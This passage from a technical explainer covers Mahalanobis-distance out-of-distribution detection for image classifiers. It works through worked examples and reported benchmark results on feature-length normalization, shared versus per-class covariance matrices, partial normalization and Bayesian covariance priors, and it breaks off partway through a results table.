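
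### How unequal lengths distort a shared covariance

Feature lengths vary partly because of the softmax layer. Doubling a feature vector doubles every product $w_c^\top z$. If the offsets $b_c$ are small, the predicted class stays the same and the softmax output becomes more confident. Training can therefore reduce the loss by lengthening the feature vectors of images that the network already classifies correctly. Ordinary training also does not force feature vectors from different classes to have the same length.

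Classes with longer vectors tend to be more spread out. If the vectors in two classes vary in direction by the same angle, the class whose vectors are four times as long has four times the spread. A tied covariance averages the two classes' variances, so it fits neither class.

Suppose two classes are equally frequent. The vectors of class A have a typical length of 40 and a standard deviation of 8 sideways, at right angles to the class mean. Class B has a typical length of 10 and a sideways standard deviation of 2. The pooled variance is

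$$\frac{8^2 + 2^2}{2} = 34$$

An input 6 units sideways from the mean of B gets a squared distance of $36/34$, or about 1.1, so the detector accepts it as ordinary. But the input is three of B's own standard deviations from the mean, so its squared distance should be $36/4 = 9$. A member of class A 16 units from its mean is only two of A's standard deviations away, but it scores $256/34$, or about 7.5, instead of 4, so the detector rejects it even though it is fairly normal for A.

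Dividing each class's feature vectors by their typical length fixes both errors. The spreads become $8/40 = 0.2$ and $2/10 = 0.2$, so the pooled variance of 0.04 is right for both classes. The displacement of 6 becomes $6/10 = 0.6$, and the squared distance is $0.36/0.04 = 9$.

L2 normalization differs slightly from this because it divides each vector by its own length. The example input lies 10 units along B's mean and 6 perpendicular to it, so its length is 11.7. After normalization, its perpendicular displacement is 0.51, and that direction contributes about 6.6 to the score, which is less than 9 but still far more than 1.1.

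This fix depends on spread growing in proportion to length. If both classes had a spread of 2 despite their different lengths, the raw features would fit a tied covariance perfectly, and normalization would create a mismatch by giving them spreads of 0.05 and 0.2. Measurements are needed to determine which case real networks resemble.

### Four measurements on real features

Müller and Hein call the tied-covariance score Mahalanobis++ when it is computed on normalized features. Most of their diagnostics use SwinV2-B, the accurate ImageNet model on which the score did poorly without normalization.

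They began with a property of Gaussians in many dimensions. If $z$ follows a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variances $\lambda_i$ along its eigenvectors, and $\mu_i$ is the coordinate of the mean along eigenvector $i$, then the squared length satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\|z\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(2\lambda_i^2 + 4\mu_i^2\lambda_i\right)$$

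By Chebyshev's inequality, this variance limits how often the squared length can be far from its average. For example, with 1,024 features, as in SwinV2-B, a variance of one in every direction and a mean vector of length 32, the squared length averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of about 78. The length itself is therefore about 45 and varies by only 2%.

Lengths can vary more than this if a few directions hold most of the variance, as they do in many networks. To account for the real variances, Müller and Hein also sampled vectors from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B features. The lengths of the sampled vectors stayed close to their class averages. The real training vectors varied much more in length, both between and within classes, and some were extremely long.

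Müller and Hein next used a quantile-quantile (QQ) plot, which compares the sorted values in a sample with those expected from a standard normal distribution. Gaussian data fall on a diagonal line. They subtracted the class mean from each training vector, projected the result onto three directions, and divided by the standard deviation. For SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another vision transformer, extreme values were far more common than in Gaussian data. Normalizing the feature vectors to a common length brought the points closer to the diagonal.

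These plots pool all classes, so heavy tails do not prove that the individual classes are non-Gaussian. In the example above, even if classes A and B were each Gaussian, about 1.4% of the pooled sideways deviations would exceed three pooled standard deviations, compared with 0.3% for a single Gaussian. Normalization could improve the plot just by making the class spreads more alike.

Müller and Hein measured differences in spread directly with a variance-deviation score. Let $\Sigma_c$ be the covariance of class $c$ alone, and let

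$$A_c = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c - \Sigma)\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

The factors $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescale the space so that the pooled variance is one in every direction. For a direction $u$ of length one, $u^\top A_c u$ is then the relative difference between the class's variance and the pooled variance. Squaring it and averaging over all directions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[(u^\top A_c u)^2\right] = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_c^2) + \mathrm{tr}(A_c)^2}{d(d+2)}$$

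where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The final score is the average over classes, and zero means that every class has exactly the pooled covariance. In the two-class example, the variances of 64 and 4 differ from 34 by 88% in either direction, so the score would be 0.78 if every direction looked the same.

For SwinV2-B, normalization reduced the score from 0.26 to 0.12, which means that the variance of a class typically differed from the pooled variance by about 51% before normalization and 35% after. The score fell from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3 and from 0.17 to 0.08 for a transformer pretrained with CLIP. Real classes therefore resemble the case in which spread grows with length, although normalization removes only part of the mismatch.

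The variance-deviation score is better for comparing treatments of one network than for comparing networks. ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network, had a raw score of 0.23 and an average FPR95 of 25.0%. The vision transformer augreg2 had a better raw score, 0.14, but a worse FPR95, 54.2%.

Müller and Hein plotted feature length against the Mahalanobis score for test images. On SwinV2-B, long vectors got high scores and short vectors got low ones, whether the images were ID or OOD. To check that length caused this, they multiplied the features of the NINCO images, which are OOD, by a constant and left the ID features unchanged. The detector flagged every NINCO image as OOD when the features were doubled, but accepted every one as ID when they were halved or set to zero.

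In the two-class example, the origin is 10 units from the mean of B, which is five standard deviations if B's standard deviation in the direction of its mean is also 2. With a pooled variance of 34 in that direction, the squared distance is only 2.9. A detector can therefore classify the whole region around the origin as in-distribution.

This weakness probably explains why Mahalanobis detectors failed on images that should be easy, such as a plain black square. Images with little variation produce small activations and therefore short feature vectors. Normalization greatly weakened the link between length and score, and the detector began to flag OOD images with short features.

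Rescaling also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID test images, the raw score rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the normalized score rejected images from 728. The standard ImageNet test has 50 images per class, so rejecting 5% of them at random would affect about 920 classes. Part of the remaining imbalance may come from some classes having more unusual pictures.

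### Detection results on 44 models

Müller and Hein compared the raw and normalized scores on 44 public ImageNet models and five OOD sets. NINCO and SSB-Hard count as near-OOD, while iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O (varied photographs) count as far-OOD. Normalization lowered mean FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. The drop was larger on the near-OOD sets (from 62.5% to 52.9%) than on the far-OOD sets (from 29.1% to 23.0%).

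| Network | Raw features, FPR95 (%) | Normalized features, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive training | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| SwinV2-L | 41.8 | 24.7 |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| EVA02-L | 19.7 | 17.7 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-L, augreg | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| Mean of all 44 models | 42.5 | 34.9 |

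The covariance matrix remains important after normalization. Müller and Hein also tested a cosine score, which uses only the angle between a feature vector and a class vector. On NINCO, SwinV2-B had an FPR95 of 45.9% with the cosine score and 31.3% with the Mahalanobis score on normalized features. Neither score depends on the feature vector's original length, but only the Mahalanobis score accounts for how much the training features vary in each direction.

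The largest improvement was for a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes apart. Its FPR95 on raw features was 95.5%, no better than the 95% expected from a random score. The contrastive loss compares normalized vectors, so it doesn't directly constrain the raw vectors' lengths. Rescaling also raised AUROC for two contrastively trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, from 59.0% to 96.8% for one and from 64.2% to 96.8% for the other.

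Two of the three models that got worse are the transformers labelled augreg for their carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization. Normalization had little to correct in these models because their feature vectors already varied little in length, their QQ plots were close to the diagonal, and length did not correlate with the OOD score. Their variance deviation was also low, at 0.05 for ViT-B both before and after normalization.

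A model's architecture is a poor guide to whether it needs normalization, because training can easily change that. The augreg2 model has the same architecture as the augreg ViT-B and started from the same pretrained weights, but its developers used a different learning rate and different augmentations in the final training stage. Its ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher (85.1% against 84.5%), but its feature vectors varied much more in length, and normalization reduced its FPR95 by 16 percentage points.

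Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests on synthetic images, mostly noise and simple patterns. A detector failed a test if it accepted at least 10% of the images. After rescaling, ConvNeXtV2-B, SwinV2-B and a CLIP transformer failed no tests, down from 5, 10 and 14 respectively. The results across all 39 models were more mixed. The number of models that passed every test rose from 4 to 19, but one ConvNeXt-B still failed 15 tests, down from 16. Another ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset, went from four failures to none.

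Normalization also helped on small images, although Müller and Hein describe the differences as smaller than on ImageNet. Across eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, mean FPR95 fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

### Normalizing part of the way

A builder does not have to choose between keeping the full length and removing it completely. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each vector by a power of its length:

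$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^{\beta}}$$

Dividing a feature vector $z$ by $\|z\|^\beta$ keeps its direction and changes its length to $\|z\|^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ gives ordinary L2 normalization. Values in between reduce differences in length, negative values increase them, and values above one reverse the vectors' order by length.

In the example with classes A and B, dividing by the square root of the typical length ($\beta = 0.5$) gives variances of 1.6 and 0.4, with a pooled variance of 1. The unusual input near B has a squared distance of 3.6, compared with 1.1 for raw features and 9 for full normalization.

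Janiak and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ varied widely between models and between OOD sets. Tuning $\beta$ on OOD images would require examples of what the detector is meant to catch, so they proposed a rule that combines two measurements and uses only ID data.

Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many directions the data fill around a given point. For each feature vector, the rule finds its $k = 50$ nearest neighbours, at distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$, and computes

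$$\mathrm{LID}(z) = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

In a region with many dimensions, most of the 50 neighbours lie almost as far away as the farthest one. The logarithms are then close to zero, so the estimate is high. $m(\beta)$ is the average of this estimate over all points.

The other measurement is the slope $s(\beta)$ of a straight line through the logarithms of the within-class eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep slope means that a few directions hold most of the variance within classes. The rule multiplies the two:

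$$P(\beta) = m(\beta)\,|s(\beta)|$$

It computes $P$ for a grid of $\beta$ values between $-2$ and $2$ and averages $P$ at the two ends. It then selects the $\beta$ inside the grid at which $P$ is farthest from that average. This is usually the peak of the curve, because $P$ usually rises and then falls as $\beta$ increases. If the curve has a valley instead, the rule selects the lowest point. If there is no clear turning point, it selects the $\beta$ with the highest $P$.

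The theoretical case for this rule is fairly weak, so its support comes mainly from its detection results. Across models with raw features, a lower $P$ was associated with better detection, yet within one model the rule usually selects the highest $P$. Janiak and colleagues note that a pattern across models need not hold within one. They also relate the two measurements to how much the log of the score varies across ID images, but a fitted formula based on intrinsic dimensionality, slope and the curvature of the eigenvalue spectrum tracked this variability with a median rank correlation of only 0.54.

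The table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over the same five OOD sets that Müller and Hein used.

| Network | Raw ($\beta = 0$) | Normalized ($\beta = 1$) | Chosen $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 models | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| Mean of 21 models | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 33.5 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 35.7 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| ViT-L, augreg | 25.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| EVA02-L | 37.0 | 37.8 | 40.2 |

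The chosen $\beta$ beat both fixed settings on seven of the 12 models in the main set. About 70% of the average improvement over full normalization came from the two augreg transformers, where the rule almost exactly matched the performance of the raw features. It helped there mainly by avoiding normalization that the models did not need. For most of the others, the gain over $\beta = 1$ was less than one percentage point. The rule can also choose badly, as it did for EVA02-L, which is only in the larger set of 21 models.

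The absolute numbers from Janiak and colleagues are not comparable with Müller and Hein's. Both studies used the same augreg ViT-B, but its raw FPR95 was 25.7% in one and 35.7% in the other, and its ImageNet accuracy was 84.5% and 78.5%, respectively. Differences in image preparation are a likely cause. Normalization also helped EVA02-L slightly in Müller and Hein's tests but hurt it slightly in those of Janiak and colleagues. A builder should therefore compare raw and normalized features using the deployed system's exact preprocessing.

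### What the discarded length can reveal

Two inputs whose feature vectors differ only in length become identical after normalization, so no later step can separate them. This is harmless when length is irrelevant, but length sometimes helps to identify OOD inputs.

For the ordinary ResNet-50, normalization improved FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD images but worsened it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD images, which outweighed the improvement. ResNet-101 also improved on near-OOD images and worsened on far-OOD images, but its average still improved. The raw feature lengths in these networks may have helped detect images that look very different from ImageNet, but Müller and Hein did not isolate the cause.

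More direct evidence comes from a detector that uses length as a separate signal. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* scores an input by how well its centred features align with the weight vector of the predicted class, and adds a filter based on feature length. In Kim and Yoon's tests, the filter reduced mean FPR95 from 62.9% to 57.4% on three ImageNet models but made no difference on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On the ImageNet models, the Mahalanobis score on normalized features had a mean FPR95 of 47.4% without using length, so the filter's gain does not show that length would improve a score that already uses the covariance well.

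It is also hard to know in advance whether OOD images will have shorter or longer features than ID images. Earlier studies found that they have shorter ones. Müller and Hein found that natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, often have longer features, while noise images tend to have shorter ones. They note that the earlier findings came mostly from simple networks with very long training. A rule that flags only short vectors could therefore miss many natural OOD images.

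To keep the length information, a builder can store each vector's length before normalizing and flag it if it is unusually high or low compared with the feature vectors of training images from the predicted class. This check would also help with very short vectors, whose direction is unreliable. An error of size 0.5 in the activations barely turns a vector of length 40, but it can completely change the direction of one of length 0.5. A vector of zeros has no direction, so the code needs an explicit rule for it.

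### Normalizing during training

Everything so far concerns networks whose training is already complete. An engineer who controls the training can instead insert the division by $\|z\|$ before the softmax layer, so that the classifier learns from normalized features. The derivative of the normalized vector shows what this changes:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{z}}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{\|z\|}\left(I - \hat{z}\hat{z}^\top\right)$$

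Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying this expression by $\hat{z}$ gives zero, so lengthening a feature vector does not change the loss. The network can no longer become more confident by producing longer feature vectors, and training can improve predictions only by changing their direction.

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, normalized features during both training and testing. This improved detection on the benchmark that Mukhoti and colleagues used for their Gaussian log-density score. Haas and colleagues suggest that normalization makes neural collapse happen earlier. In neural collapse, which appears late in training, the features of each class shrink towards the class mean, and the class means move to equal distances from one another. Tight, well-separated classes leave more of the feature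 space empty, and an OOD input that falls there is easier to detect.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* offers some support for that explanation. It reports that layers with stronger neural collapse were better for OOD detection but generalized less well. This suggests a link between collapse and detection, but it does not show that collapse is why normalization helps. A network with strongly collapsed features may also be worse at adapting to new data.

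The follow-up by the same three researchers, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023), emphasizes training speed. Its results were competitive with those of more elaborate methods after a fraction of the training time, 60 passes through the training data for a ResNet-18 and 100 for a ResNet-50. It also uses length differently, training the classifier on normalized features and then using the vector's length before normalization as the OOD score. Because confident predictions no longer lengthen the vectors during training, length may better reflect how strongly an input activates the patterns the network has learned.

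Logit normalization, a related technique, rescales class scores instead of feature vectors during training. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* found that it causes feature collapse. In the same paper, adding a loss term that makes training sensitive to distances between features improved a wide range of detectors.

Normalizing features during training is often impractical because many of the strongest public models come from training runs that an ordinary builder cannot repeat. Müller and Hein illustrate this with SSD+, a detector that normalizes features during contrastive training. On a ResNet-50, its best FPR95 was 65.7%, while normalizing the features of a publicly available ConvNeXtV2-L after training gave 18.4%. Most of this gap probably comes from the much stronger network rather than the timing of normalization, but only normalizing after training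 lets a builder use such a network without retraining it.

### Scores built on normalized features

Several newer detectors take normalized features as their starting point. Kim and Yoon's MahaVar keeps the distance to the nearest class and adds information about the distances to all the others. With higher values meaning more unusual, the score is

$$s(z) = \min_c D_c(\hat{z}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\left[D_c(\hat{z})\right]$$

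where $\mathrm{Var}_c$ is the variance of the distances across classes and $\alpha$ sets its weight. An ID image is usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, so its distances vary a great deal. An OOD image tends to be moderately far from every class, which gives a smaller variance and a higher score.

Kim and Yoon tested normalization and the variance term separately on a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B, with ImageNet as the known data.

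| Score | Mean FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw features, nearest-class distance | 62.9 |
| Raw features, with variance term | 52.3 |
| Normalized features, nearest-class distance | 47.4 |
| Normalized features, with variance term | 44.7 |

Normalization alone reduced FPR95 by 15 percentage points, which independently supports Müller and Hein's result. Adding the variance term reduced it by almost three more points. The variance term cannot replace the nearest-class distance, because it had an FPR95 of 88.9% on its own.

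The variance term raised AUROC by 1.2 points on ResNet-50 and Swin-B but by only 0.3 on ViT-B, which has fewer features (768) than classes (1,000). Kim and Yoon explain the smaller gain by noting that 1,000 class means can be equally far apart only in a space of at least 999 dimensions. They tuned MahaVar's $\alpha$ for each network on validation data that included OOD images. A version without $\alpha$ did slightly better on ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 40.0% against 41.3%, but it lacks the theoretical guarantee they derived for the original.

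*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) measures the distance to the predicted class instead of the nearest class, so that each tissue class can have its own threshold. *MM++* (2026) joins normalized features from several layers into one vector. Ray normalizes feature vectors to keep a single high-variance direction from dominating the covariance. Normalization also shrinks every variance, so any constant added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix has to shrink as well.

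Features can also be centred before they are normalized, and *Open Horizons* (2025) does this by subtracting the mean of all training features. In a network that ends in a ReLU, every activation is zero or positive, so all feature vectors share a large common component and point in broadly similar directions. Centring removes that component, so differences between classes account for more of the angle between vectors. However, inputs near the overall mean become very short vectors with unreliable directions. Kim and Yoon's theory assumes centred features, but their implementation does not centre them. The variance-deviation score needs only labelled training data, so a builder can compute it for raw features, normalized features, and features that are centred and then normalized before fitting the final detector.

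## One shared covariance matrix or one per class

Lee and colleagues' score uses one covariance matrix for all classes, while DDU uses one per class. If the classes' feature distributions differ in shape, a shared matrix is biased, and collecting more training images does not remove the error. Separate matrices avoid this bias but are noisier, because each is estimated from the images of a single class.

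### Bias and noise

Length normalization makes class shapes more alike, but it mainly corrects differences in overall size. Classes can also spread in different directions. Suppose class A has a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and class B has the reverse. If the classes are equally frequent, the tied covariance has a variance of 5 in both directions.

A point 5 units above A's mean is five of A's standard deviations away, so its squared distance should be 25, but the tied matrix gives 5. A point 6 units to the right is only two standard deviations away, so its squared distance should be 4, but the tied matrix gives 7.2. If B is far away, the tied score wrongly ranks the second point as more unusual than the first.

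Separate covariance matrices are noisier because they have more values to estimate from the same data. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries. For 512 features, a shared matrix has 131,328 entries and 100 separate ones have about 13.1 million. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 provide 25.6 million activations, or about 195 per entry for the shared matrix and two per entry for the separate ones.

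A class can also have too few images for its matrix to have an inverse. The deviations of $n$ images from their own mean add up to zero, so they span at most $n-1$ directions:

$$\operatorname{rank}(\hat\Sigma_c) \le n_c - 1$$

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class has rank at most 499. With 512 features, the estimated variance is zero in at least 13 directions, and the distance formula divides by zero. Pooling the deviations from the class means across all 100 classes raises the limit on rank from sample size to 49,900, well above the number of features.

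Having slightly more images than features is not enough either. If the features are Gaussian and the estimate uses the divisor $n-1$, the inverse is too large on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\Sigma_c^{-1}\big] = \frac{n-1}{n-d-2}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}$$

An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images. With that many images and 768 features, the factor is 2.45. Training images have an average squared distance of about 767 from their class mean, but new images from the same class average about 1,880, so a threshold set on the training images would reject almost all of the new images. For a tied matrix estimated from all 1.28 million images, the factor is only 1.0006.

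### Why separate matrices need the log-determinant

When each class has its own matrix, the class with the smallest squared distance may not be the one with the highest density. Take a single feature and two classes with standard deviations of 1 and 10. If an input lies 3 units from the first mean and 25 from the second, its squared distances are

$$\frac{3^2}{1^2} = 9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{25^2}{10^2} = 6.25$$

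The second class is closer by this measure. But its Gaussian spreads the same total probability over a range ten times as wide, so its density is lower at any given number of standard deviations. The log-density accounts for this by adding the logarithm of the variance to the squared distance:

$$9 + \log 1 = 9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 6.25 + \log 100 \approx 10.9$$

A smaller total means a higher density, so the first class gives the input the higher density, by a factor of about 2.5.

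The added term is the log-determinant, the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. With many features, small differences between classes add up. If one class has a 10% larger standard deviation than another in each of 512 directions, its log-determinant is larger by about 98, while the squared distance of an ordinary Gaussian input has a standard deviation of only 32. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the distance alone only when the covariance is tied, and the full log-density otherwise.

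The log-determinant does not compensate for an almost singular covariance matrix. Suppose a direction has a true variance of 0.01 but an estimated variance of $10^{-10}$. The error lowers the log-determinant by about 18, which makes the class look denser. But a new image that deviates by 0.1 in that direction, one true standard deviation, adds 100 million to the squared distance.

### Reducing the dimension before fitting separate Gaussians

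Ahuja and colleagues used a small experiment to question the softmax argument for a shared matrix. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and plotted its two logits. The two clusters had clearly different shapes. They also pointed out that the argument applies only to the final layer, while Lee and colleagues used shared matrices throughout the network.

Ahuja and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions so that they had enough images to estimate each matrix. They averaged neighbouring activations in very large layers, then applied PCA and kept 99.5% of the variance. This removed up to 90% of the dimensions. They compared three density models on a small network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on a ResNet and a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. They tested each network on two OOD sets and a set of adversarially altered images. The table gives the mean AUROC in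 percent over these nine tests.

| Layer or block | Tied covariance | One Gaussian per class | Several Gaussians per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83.5 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| Second to last | 84.8 | 90.8 | 90.3 |
| Third to last | 79.9 | 88.9 | 88.0 |

Separate matrices helped most in the inner layers, where the softmax argument does not apply, but the gains were uneven. Separate matrices raised AUROC from 51.1% to 78.1% for the DenseNet's third-to-last block on house numbers, but the tied matrix was slightly better in the ResNet's inner blocks on scene photographs. Using several Gaussians per class added many parameters but did not consistently improve results.

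The tied and separate models had classification accuracies within one percentage point of each other at every layer, so accuracy is little help in choosing between them for OOD detection.

A follow-up paper, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020), measured how many directions the features vary in. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the 512 features at the outermost layer tested had rank 85, so even a shared covariance matrix has no inverse there. Only 29 directions held 99.5% of the variance. After PCA reduces the features to these directions, each class's 5,000 images are plenty to estimate a 29 × 29 matrix. An inner layer, also with 512 features, needed 463 directions to hold the same share of the variance.

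Ndiour and colleagues applied PCA either to all classes together or to each class separately. Separate PCA can fit each cluster more closely, but it makes densities harder to compare between classes. If one class keeps 20 directions and another keeps 30, their densities have different units, and rescaling all the features can change which class has the higher density.

Ndiour and colleagues' log-density with separate matrices beat the tied Mahalanobis score on 13 of 20 combinations of network, layer and OOD set. At the outermost layer of a network trained on house numbers, AUROC on CIFAR-10 images was 92.3% with the tied score and 96.8% with theirs. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, the two scores were almost equal at that layer (95.2% tied, 95.0% separate). They also chose the amount of reduction using a separate OOD set, Tiny ImageNet, whereas an ordinary tied score has no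 such setting to tune.

Dimension reduction can also make the score miss an OOD input that differs from the training data only in directions that PCA has removed. Ndiour and colleagues therefore also tested the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the original feature vector and its reconstruction from the kept directions.

### DDU's separate matrices

Mukhoti and colleagues kept all the features and instead trained the network with spectral normalization. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over 25 training runs, for a Wide-ResNet (a ResNet with more channels).

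| Training data | OOD inputs | Softmax entropy, ordinary training | Log-density, ordinary training | Log-density, spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4 | 96.1 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.5 | 78.1 | 83.1 |

On CIFAR-100, separate covariance matrices for each class detected house numbers well, but without spectral normalization they were worse than softmax entropy at detecting Tiny ImageNet images. This Wide-ResNet has 640 features and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so each class's matrix has zero variance in at least 141 directions.

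On ImageNet-O, a difficult set, the log-density reached 59.4% with a ResNet-50, 63.2% with a wider ResNet and 51.7% with VGG-16. Softmax entropy was near 50% for all three networks, and ensembles of three networks reached at most 58.0%, so the low scores are partly due to the images. Both ResNets have 2,048 features, so each class's covariance matrix has at least 749 directions with no estimated variance. Storing 1,000 covariance matrices of this size in single precision takes about 17 gigabytes.

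DDU's software avoids the missing inverses by adding a small constant to the diagonal of every class matrix. AWS Fortuna's *Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.ddu*, which adapts the original code, lists twelve constants to try: zero, the smallest normal double-precision number, and the powers of ten from $10^{-10}$ to 0.1. The code is meant to use the first constant that lets the calculation succeed. That constant prevents a crash, but it may be far too small for a reliable score, as the example with a variance of $10^{-10}$ shows.

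Mukhoti and colleagues mainly compare their method with softmax scores, other single-pass methods and ensembles. These comparisons do not include Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix fitted to the same features. The results therefore show that one covariance matrix per class can work well, but not that it works better than a shared one.

### The case for sharing

The tied matrix remains the usual choice. Janiak and colleagues, for example, include it in their definition of Mahalanobis detectors. Müller and Hein, commenting on earlier work rather than their own experiments, note that Gaussian mixtures have worked in small settings with changes to training, but that attempts to apply them to existing ImageNet-scale networks have so far failed.

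The problem is most severe for rare classes. In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes have many images and the others have few. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, tested all four combinations of raw or normalized features with separate or pooled covariance matrices on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives mean AUROC in percent over the seven networks trained without OOD images.

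| Features | Covariance | Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Long-tailed CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | One per class | 58.7 | 56.4 |
| Raw | Pooled | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| Normalized | One per class | 77.3 | 70.7 |
| Normalized | Pooled | 80.8 | 77.0 |

Pooling made detection worse on raw features. In the networks that Peng and colleagues plotted, rare classes had feature vectors 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as those of common classes. A pooled matrix also weights each class by its number of images, so it mostly describes the common classes. Normalization removed the difference in length, and pooling then improved detection by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 on CIFAR-100. The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, as the rank limit would suggest.

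Peng and colleagues also measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry a meaningful share of the variance. Across four networks on long-tailed CIFAR-100, the median was 3.3 for separate matrices on raw features and 115.5 for pooled matrices on normalized features.

Their per-class score takes the smallest distance without adding the log-determinant of each class's covariance matrix, so it may do worse partly because it compares classes incorrectly. Adding the log-determinant would not have been a simple fix, because for a rare class it depends mostly on the constant added to the matrix's diagonal.

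### Separate matrices with a common prior

A builder can also estimate a matrix for each class while pulling all of them towards a common shape. To find out whether this was worthwhile, Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, first tested whether class covariances differ by more than chance. They took features from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, kept 128 principal components, and measured the distance between the covariance matrices of every pair of classes:

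$$\delta(\hat\Sigma_j, \hat\Sigma_k) = \left[\sum_{i=1}^{128} (\log \rho_i)^2\right]^{1/2}$$

Here $\rho_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma_j^{-1}\hat\Sigma_k$, which are the ratios of the two classes' variances along a shared set of directions. Identical matrices have a distance of zero. If one class had twice the variance of the other in every direction, the distance would be about 7.8.

Estimated covariance matrices differ even when the true ones are equal, so Linderman and colleagues simulated 1,000 classes with the same true covariance and the same average number of images. The distances between the real classes' estimated matrices were systematically larger than those in the simulation. However, the simulated features were Gaussian, and heavy tails also make estimated covariances vary more.

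Müller and Hein's variance-deviation scores support the same conclusion. If the classes were Gaussian with equal covariances, sampling noise alone would give a score of about $2/(n-1)$, or 0.0016 for 1,280 images per class. Their models scored between 0.05 and 0.26 on raw features. Moderately heavy tails would not explain a gap this large.

Linderman and colleagues then modelled each class covariance as a draw from an inverse Wishart distribution, a standard distribution over covariance matrices, centred on the tied matrix $\Sigma$. A number $\nu_0$ controls how closely the classes follow that centre. If the prior on the class means is weak, the average estimate for a class with $N_k$ images is approximately

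$$\frac{(\nu_0 - d - 1)\,\Sigma + N_k\,\hat\Sigma_k}{(\nu_0 - d - 1) + N_k}$$

The prior acts like $\nu_0 - d - 1$ extra images with the shared shape. If that number is 500, a class with 5,000 images gets 91% of its estimate from its own data, a class with 500 gets half, and a class with five gets 1%. A very large $\nu_0$ gives the tied model, and a value close to $d+1$ gives separate matrices. The method selects the $\nu_0$ under which the training features are most probable, usually in about ten iterations.

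The score compares how probable a feature vector is under the known classes with how probable it is under a class not yet seen:

$$\log \sum_{k} \frac{N_k}{N}\,\frac{p(z \mid \text{class } k)}{p(z \mid \text{new class})}$$

A low score marks the input as OOD. Each probability averages over plausible means and covariances, which gives a Student's t distribution instead of a Gaussian. Its heavier tails reflect the uncertainty about a class with few images. With a tied covariance, the score closely follows the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance under one Gaussian fitted to all the training data.

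Linderman and colleagues tested three versions with class-specific covariances. The full model estimates a complete matrix for each class. The diagonal model estimates one variance per direction for each class, after rotating the features so that the average within-class covariance is diagonal. The coupled model adds a size factor for each class, because classes with above-average variance in one direction usually had above-average variance in most others. The table gives AUROC in percent on near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

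| Model | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 89.8 / 92.4 | 80.2 / 83.0 | 79.3 / 92.7 |
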